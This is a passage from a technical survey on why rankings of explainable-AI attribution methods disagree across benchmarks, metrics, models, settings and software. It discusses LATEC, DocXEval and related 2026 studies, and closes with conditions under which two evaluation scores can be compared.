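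Starting from the failed test and removing one difficulty at a time caught a problem that occurs only when two difficulties are combined. But if noise and correlation were each enough to ruin the explanation, removing either one would change nothing, and the tester would have to remove both at once. The row with 20 inputs is also a less controlled comparison than the others, because the tester has to rebuild the network for the smaller set.

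The tester should then repeat the test on the original network and the real records with 10,000 similar patients. If the score rises to about 0.8, the setting was the main cause there too. If it stays near 0.42, the original network must do something that the additive one does not, such as combining inputs in ways that a linear model can't describe.

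## Why rankings of methods change from one test to the next

The blame problem concerns one poor score, but the same uncertainties affect comparisons between methods. Researchers who test the same explanation methods often rank them differently. The simplest reason is that they use different metrics, or measures of explanation quality. The table shows invented scores for three methods, where 1 is perfect.

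| Method | Removal test | Stability under noise | Overlap with experts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Each metric has a different winner, yet the averages in the last column are equal. The choice of method still matters. For example, an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model depends on has good reason to prefer A to C.

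The averages also depend on how many metrics of each kind the tester includes. If we add a second removal test that gives the same scores as the first, the averages become 0.675 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.525 for C. A now ranks first, although the second test adds no new information about any of the methods.

### LATEC

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) measured such disagreements on a large scale. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 explanation methods and three types of data: images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds, which describe an object's surface as a set of points in space. For each type, it uses three datasets and three model designs, one of them a transformer. Some methods don't run on every model, which leaves 378 combinations of method, model and dataset. Applying 20 metrics to each gives 7,560 combinations, each tested on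 50 inputs.

Eleven of the metrics are meant to measure faithfulness. Six measure robustness, or whether an explanation stays the same under small changes, and three measure complexity, or how concise it is.

Klein and colleagues also tabulated 18 earlier studies of image explanations. Most of the table is empty because each study tested only a few of the methods, and some of the filled cells contradict one another. Grad-CAM, for example, was rated good or bad depending on the set-up. Expected Gradients, also called Gradient SHAP, repeats Integrated Gradients from many starting points. It was one of the best methods in LATEC, but none of the 18 studies had tested it.

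The new results also contradicted earlier studies. Kernel SHAP did badly on images, although an earlier study with smaller images had found it faithful and robust. VarGrad did not substantially improve faithfulness, although it had been one of the two best methods in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test.

#### Do the metrics agree more than chance?

The table shows where five methods ranked among the 17 on images, according to four of the faithfulness metrics. ROAD is Rong and colleagues' removal test, which fills each gap from neighbouring pixels. Sufficiency checks whether inputs with similar explanations get the same output.

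| Method | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| LRP | 14 | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| LRP Attention | 4 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 10 | 9 |

LRP Attention, which traces relevance back through a transformer's attention weights, came first on three of the 11 faithfulness metrics and last on another. Its average rank of 7.5 is slightly better than the middle rank of 9, but its ranks have a standard deviation of 6.0, more than the 4.9 expected from ranks drawn at random.

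Klein and colleagues tested whether each method's ranks on metrics of the same kind varied significantly less than random ranks would. On images, the ranks of Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP were consistent by this test in a large majority of cases. The ranks of Occlusion, DeepLIFT, ScoreCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) and Input × Gradient (which multiplies the gradient by the input's value) were consistent in only about 27% of cases.

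The researchers accepted a 10% risk of a false positive, so random ranks would have passed the test for agreement about 10% of the time. The metrics agreed about these four methods more often than chance alone would explain, but in most cases they didn't clearly agree. Metrics can also agree that a method performs badly, as with Kernel SHAP, which most of them ranked near the bottom.

#### The proposed ranking scheme

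To reduce the influence of any one metric, Klein and colleagues propose the following procedure for each type of data.

1. Put each metric's scores on a common scale and take the median for every combination of dataset and model.
2. Average these medians, so that each method has one score per metric.
3. Rank the methods separately on each metric.
4. Report each method's mean and median rank, together with the standard deviation of its ranks.

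Averaging ranks improves on averaging raw scores, because one metric with a very wide range can't dominate the result. The standard deviation also shows disagreement that the mean hides. But ranks discard the size of the differences, so a negligible lead counts as much as a large one.

The scheme also gives every metric equal weight, even when several provide the same information. On the medical scans, three of the 11 faithfulness metrics ranked all 17 methods identically, and largely in the order the results table lists them, probably because many scores were tied and the software broke the ties by position. Without those three metrics, LRP Attention falls from second to ninth for faithfulness, and DeepLIFT rises from fifth to first.

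The complexity metrics treat every pixel separately, so a compact highlighted region counts as more complex than a few scattered pixels. Klein and colleagues consider this counter-intuitive and advise caution with results from these metrics.

The LATEC researchers' main recommendation is to try Expected Gradients first, because it was consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. This recommendation is too strong for point clouds, where the method's average faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the middle rank of 7.5. LATEC also compares methods only with one another, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't establish how faithful any of them is.

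### DocXEval

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on scanned documents, with 13 methods, 17 metrics, four models and eight datasets. The models sorted documents into categories, labelled the words on forms and receipts, or answered questions about a page. Two models used only text, one also used the layout, and one used the image as well.

Occlusion ranked first for faithfulness, and the researchers judged it the most reliable method overall. In LATEC, its average faithfulness rank on images was 9.3 out of 17, about the middle. Gradient SHAP, which did best in LATEC under another name, was not in the top four for faithfulness or robustness here.

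Part of the difference may come from the experimental design, because Saifullah and colleagues used the same replacement values in the explanation methods as in the removal tests. Occlusion scores an input by how much the output changes after such a replacement, which is close to what those tests measure. RISE had a similar advantage on the deletion test.

Kernel SHAP had only 200 altered copies of each document to work from. It fits a linear model with one unknown score for each word or image patch in each kind of input, and a document can have more than a thousand of these. Each copy gives one equation, and 200 equations are too few to determine that many scores, so its low rank is weak evidence of how it would do with more copies.

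Many of the differences in rank were not statistically significant, and two metrics hardly distinguished the methods. Monotonicity is scored as either 0 or 1, and the score was nearly always 0 because one small bump in an otherwise smooth curve is enough for a 0. Infidelity scores were almost the same for every method except the two based on attention.

Five of the other faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with one another. LATEC's result was less encouraging, but the two benchmarks measure agreement differently. LATEC measures how widely one method's ranks vary across all the metrics, so a single outlying metric can make overall agreement look poor. Saifullah and colleagues correlate the metrics in pairs, so an outlying metric affects only the pairs that include it. Metrics that use the same replacement values may also share errors.

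The three methods with the best average ranks across all the criteria produced different explanations of the same model, and their ranks don't show which explanation is right. On a collection of scanned business documents, raw attention assigned most of the importance to the image, which supplied up to 80% of the top-ranked inputs. Occlusion also favored the image but gave more weight to text and layout, while Integrated Gradients favored the text.

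### Different models and data

A method's rank can depend heavily on the type of data. In LATEC, LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank on images (14.7 out of 17) and the best on point clouds (5.2 out of 14). Klein and colleagues link this difference to the smaller number of inputs in a point cloud. Within one type of data, however, they found that rankings were mostly similar across datasets and models. The main exceptions were LRP and the Grad-CAM family.

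*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about models. The study applied 13 methods to eight image models, of which one was a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and seven were transformers or hybrids of the two designs. All the models received the same photographs, processed in the same way.

One metric was the hit rate, measured here against a box around the object instead of an expert's outline. Another was the share of the map's total score inside the object's exact outline. The table gives both metrics for two methods on four of the models.

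| Model | Grad-CAM, hit rate | Grad-CAM, share in outline | VarGrad, hit rate | VarGrad, share in outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 (standard transformer) | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B (attention within small windows) | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (a cheaper form of attention) | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

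The two methods tie on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM is clearly ahead on the next two models and far behind on the last, where its hit rate is below the 0.61 that a random point would get. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that EfficientViT's attention spreads information so evenly across the image that Grad-CAM's peak lands in the wrong place.

They ranked the methods by hit rate on each model and correlated the rankings for every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That seems to contradict LATEC, but several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy. LATEC has no metric that compares a map with the object's location, and it includes a narrower range of image models. The hit rate also barely separates most methods on ResNet-50, where eight of the 11 applicable methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98. Differences of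 0.01 or 0.02 decide much of that order, which lowers its correlation with the other rankings. Both studies found that the Grad-CAM family is sensitive to the design of the model.

### Settings

A method's rank can depend on how much effort the testers put into its settings. Klein and colleagues tuned each method by looking at its maps, while Belaid and colleagues used default settings. Both approaches are reasonable, since tuning shows what a method can do and defaults show what a typical user will get, but a tuned score from one paper can't be compared with a default score from another. Klein and colleagues found that reasonable changes of settings did not overturn their results, but they checked only the top five methods. They report that LIME and Kernel SHAP, which ranked low on images, depend strongly on how the user groups the pixels.

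The metrics also have settings, such as how many inputs to remove. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of inputs and checks whether the output falls more when the removed inputs have higher scores. Nishankar and colleagues removed 224 pixels at a time, less than 1% of the image, and did this 20 times per photograph. Every method's average correlation was close to zero, between −0.072 and 0.085, and the metric couldn't distinguish between the methods. In *DocXEval*, the same metric removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the inputs, ranked the methods in much the same order each time, and correlated strongly with several other metrics. The type of data also differed, so the number of inputs removed may not be the only reason the results differed. Nishankar and colleagues accept that their conclusion applies only to the settings they used.

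### Different software for the same method

In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) ran Integrated Gradients in two software packages on the same network. The network detects right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, from an electrocardiogram (ECG). Both runs used a baseline of zero and 50 steps.

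Over 443 recordings, the two packages' Integrated Gradients scores had an average rank correlation of −0.14, slightly below the zero expected for unrelated rankings. No recording had a correlation above 0.5. Four other methods gave identical results in different packages when their settings matched, which suggests that the fault is specific to Integrated Gradients. Peter and colleagues don't identify its cause.

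In the example shown, only one package highlighted the M-shaped wave that cardiologists look for. That doesn't prove the package is correct, because the network might use something else. A better check would be completeness, the property that Integrated Gradients scores, with enough steps, must add up to the model's output for the recording minus its output for the zero input. If a package's scores don't add up to that difference, it has made an error or is explaining a different output.

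Nishankar and colleagues had a similar problem with Grad-CAM. On ViT-B/16, its instability score (lower is better) was 1.94 in their main results and 0.27 when they repeated the test on 100 images with different code. The second score would have moved Grad-CAM from ninth place to third on that model.

### Methods that run on only some models

In the comparison by Nishankar and colleagues, the two attention-based methods run on only one of the eight models. The researchers report no scores for these methods on the other seven and exclude both from the significance tests. In LATEC, the attention-based methods run on one of the three models for each type of data, so their averages come from the transformer alone.

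Averaging each method's scores over only the models it runs on can reverse a ranking. Suppose method A scores 0.9 on a convolutional network and 0.5 on a transformer, for an average of 0.7. Method B runs only on the transformer and scores 0.6. A has the higher average, even though B scores higher on the transformer, the only model where we can compare them.

### Who chooses the tests

Researchers who introduce a method usually also choose the metrics for testing it. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) observes that new methods for counterfactual explanations generally beat older ones on selected metrics. (A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would change the output.) This pattern doesn't prove bias, since a researcher may design a method for a particular purpose and test it for that purpose.

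LATEC's results show how much the choice of metric can change a ranking. On images, 13 of the 17 methods ranked in the top three on at least one of the 11 faithfulness metrics. LRP came first on sufficiency but between 11th and 16th on the other ten, so a paper that reported only sufficiency could present LRP as the most faithful method even if all its numbers were correct.

### Too few runs or people

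Some changes in ranking are due to chance. Nishankar and colleagues ran their main tests with a single random seed, and a few extreme images could dominate an average. When they repeated the stability test on 100 photographs, the instability of Grad-CAM++ on one model had a median of 0.71 but an average of 276, largely because one photograph scored about 23,000.

The study may also have used fewer images than intended. It reports using 1,000 photographs throughout, but on three of the eight models, all 33 hit rates are multiples of 0.02, such as 0.86 and 0.92. We would expect this pattern if those scores came from 50 photographs, because each photograph would then change a score by 0.02.

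More images would not be enough for claims about models in general, because the number of models limits those. Nishankar and colleagues compared 11 methods by their average ranks over the eight models. The smallest significant difference between two average ranks is

CD = q × √[k(k + 1) ÷ 6N],

where k is the number of methods, N is the number of models, and q is about 3.22 for 11 methods. This gives 5.34, nearly half of the whole scale. Halving it would take 32 models.

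Rankings also depend on who judges the explanations. Stefanowski reports a survey, from a master's thesis by Zofia Frackowiak, in which 148 people picked the best explanations for photographs of ten kinds of animal. ProtoPNet, which compares an image with typical parts it has learned, got 1,045 points. ACE, which looks for recurring concepts, got 763, and RISE got 643. But ACE won for the bison and nearly tied for the elephant, and people with no experience of explanation methods preferred it. With other animals or other participants, a different method might have won. The two fraud studies relied on only three analysts, and neither found a significant difference in accuracy between the explanation methods.

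### Proposed remedies

#### Fixed test conditions

The most direct remedy is for everyone to use the same data, models and settings, as Nishankar and colleagues did within their own study. This prevents accidental differences in setup from being mistaken for differences between methods. Peter and colleagues go further and call for shared, community-run software.

But someone still has to choose the fixed conditions, and every study that uses them shares their faults. A standard replacement value of zero would permanently favour the methods that suit it, and a bug in the shared software would affect every study at once. Developers could also tune new methods to the standard test. It would be better to fix several conditions in advance and report in how many of them one method beats another. This takes more computing time, but it shows whether a lead holds under most replacement values or depends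 on a single one.

#### Reporting cards for metrics

In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) propose that every paper introducing a new metric include a standard one-page description of it. Their review of 11 surveys found that papers often introduce metrics without naming the property they measure, the conditions in which they are valid or how sensitive they are to changes. Disagreements between metrics often go unmentioned, and some metrics have no published code.

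The card records these details, along with how a method could score well without being any better, when the metric is known to fail, and which metric should take priority if two conflict. It would help readers notice when two papers use "faithfulness" in different senses. It takes little effort, and Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that conferences could add it to the checklists authors already complete.

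The card, however, has no field for whether a high or a low score is good, and the worked example shows why it needs one. The example, which covers the area under the deletion curve, includes a warning that a method could get a "high" score by picking pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural. In the original test, that would give a low score, which is the good result. The card also has no separate field for the exact settings of each run. It is published with a new metric, but many changes in ranking arise later, when other researchers use that metric in different ways. Nobody has yet tested whether the cards make results easier to compare.

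#### Claims about one model and one method

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that researchers should stop calling a model's explanations stable based on a single method. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's heat maps before and after the final stage of training. They made the maps with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two methods related to Grad-CAM, and used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

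Overlap in the table is the IoU of the highlighted regions before and after. Correlation compares the values of the two maps pixel by pixel. For both measures, a higher score means the map is more stable.

| Network | LayerCAM, overlap | Grad-CAM++, overlap | LayerCAM, correlation | Grad-CAM++, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
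| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable model under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Only the top two models change places, and ResNet50V2 comes last both times, although Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal. They treat ResNet50V2 as a failure under both methods, but it is the most stable of the three under both when stability is measured by correlation. Anyone making a claim about stability therefore has to specify the metric as well as the model and the method.

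They want journals and conferences to require at least two methods with different mathematical foundations, and regulators to specify the method when they approve a medical device. The second proposal is sensible, because a hospital that switches methods would otherwise give doctors explanations that nobody had checked. They consider the objection that a single well-chosen method is enough, and reply that no accepted rule exists for matching methods to models.

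Such narrow claims give little guidance to someone with a new model. Elangovan and Ting go beyond their evidence when they recommend DenseNet201's type of design for medical use based on three networks and two related methods. Stability may not even be desirable here, because the final stage of training changed the networks, so a faithful map may have had to change too.

#### Define the purpose first

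A more basic criticism is that researchers are comparing methods before agreeing what the methods are for. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and only 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

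They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. The 24 who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques. Over half of all respondents had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, while 29% mentioned solid research behind it. Although 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, about three-quarters had found explanations at least moderately helpful.

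Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for papers: a precise aim, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness that fits the aim, a concrete use, and an evaluation with the intended users. They argue that explanation research has no clear sign of progress equivalent to deep learning's gains in predictive accuracy. This is their reply to the objection that deep learning advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a theory of it.

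A clear definition is the best answer to disagreements between tests that measure different things, as with marginal and conditional Shapley values, but it doesn't prevent every disagreement. Integrated Gradients has an exact formula, yet two packages gave conflicting scores for the same ECGs. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite counterfactual explanations as a model of clear definition. But according to Stefanowski, even very similar counterfactual methods give quite different answers, their metrics often conflict, and no single method is best.

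### When two scores may be compared

Two scores can show that one explanation method did better than another on a particular test only if at least the following conditions hold.

1. **The same question:** both scores use the same metric, with the same formula, the same reference and the same direction.
2. **The same cases:** both methods explain the same output of the same trained model for the same inputs. If a method fails on some inputs or doesn't run on some models, the comparison leaves them out for both.
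3. **The same test settings:** the replacement value, the number of inputs removed at a time, the treatment of negative scores and any threshold are identical.
4. **Comparable effort:** both methods run on default settings, or both get similar tuning on data that the test doesn't use. Each has enough samples for the number of inputs.
5. **Checked software:** the testers name the package and version, and have confirmed on a small case with a known answer that it calculates what the method's definition requires.
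6. **A difference larger than chance:** the gap exceeds the variation between random seeds, images and, where relevant, people. The threshold for significance takes account of how many methods and metrics the researchers tried.

A claim about models in general also needs several models, chosen before anyone sees the results.

The rankings in LATEC and *DocXEval* don't meet the second and third conditions because their models, data and settings all differ, so Occlusion can rank first in one and in the middle of the other without contradiction. Scores from separate papers will seldom meet all six conditions. Someone choosing a method for a particular model can avoid most of this difficulty by running the candidates on that model with the same inputs and test.
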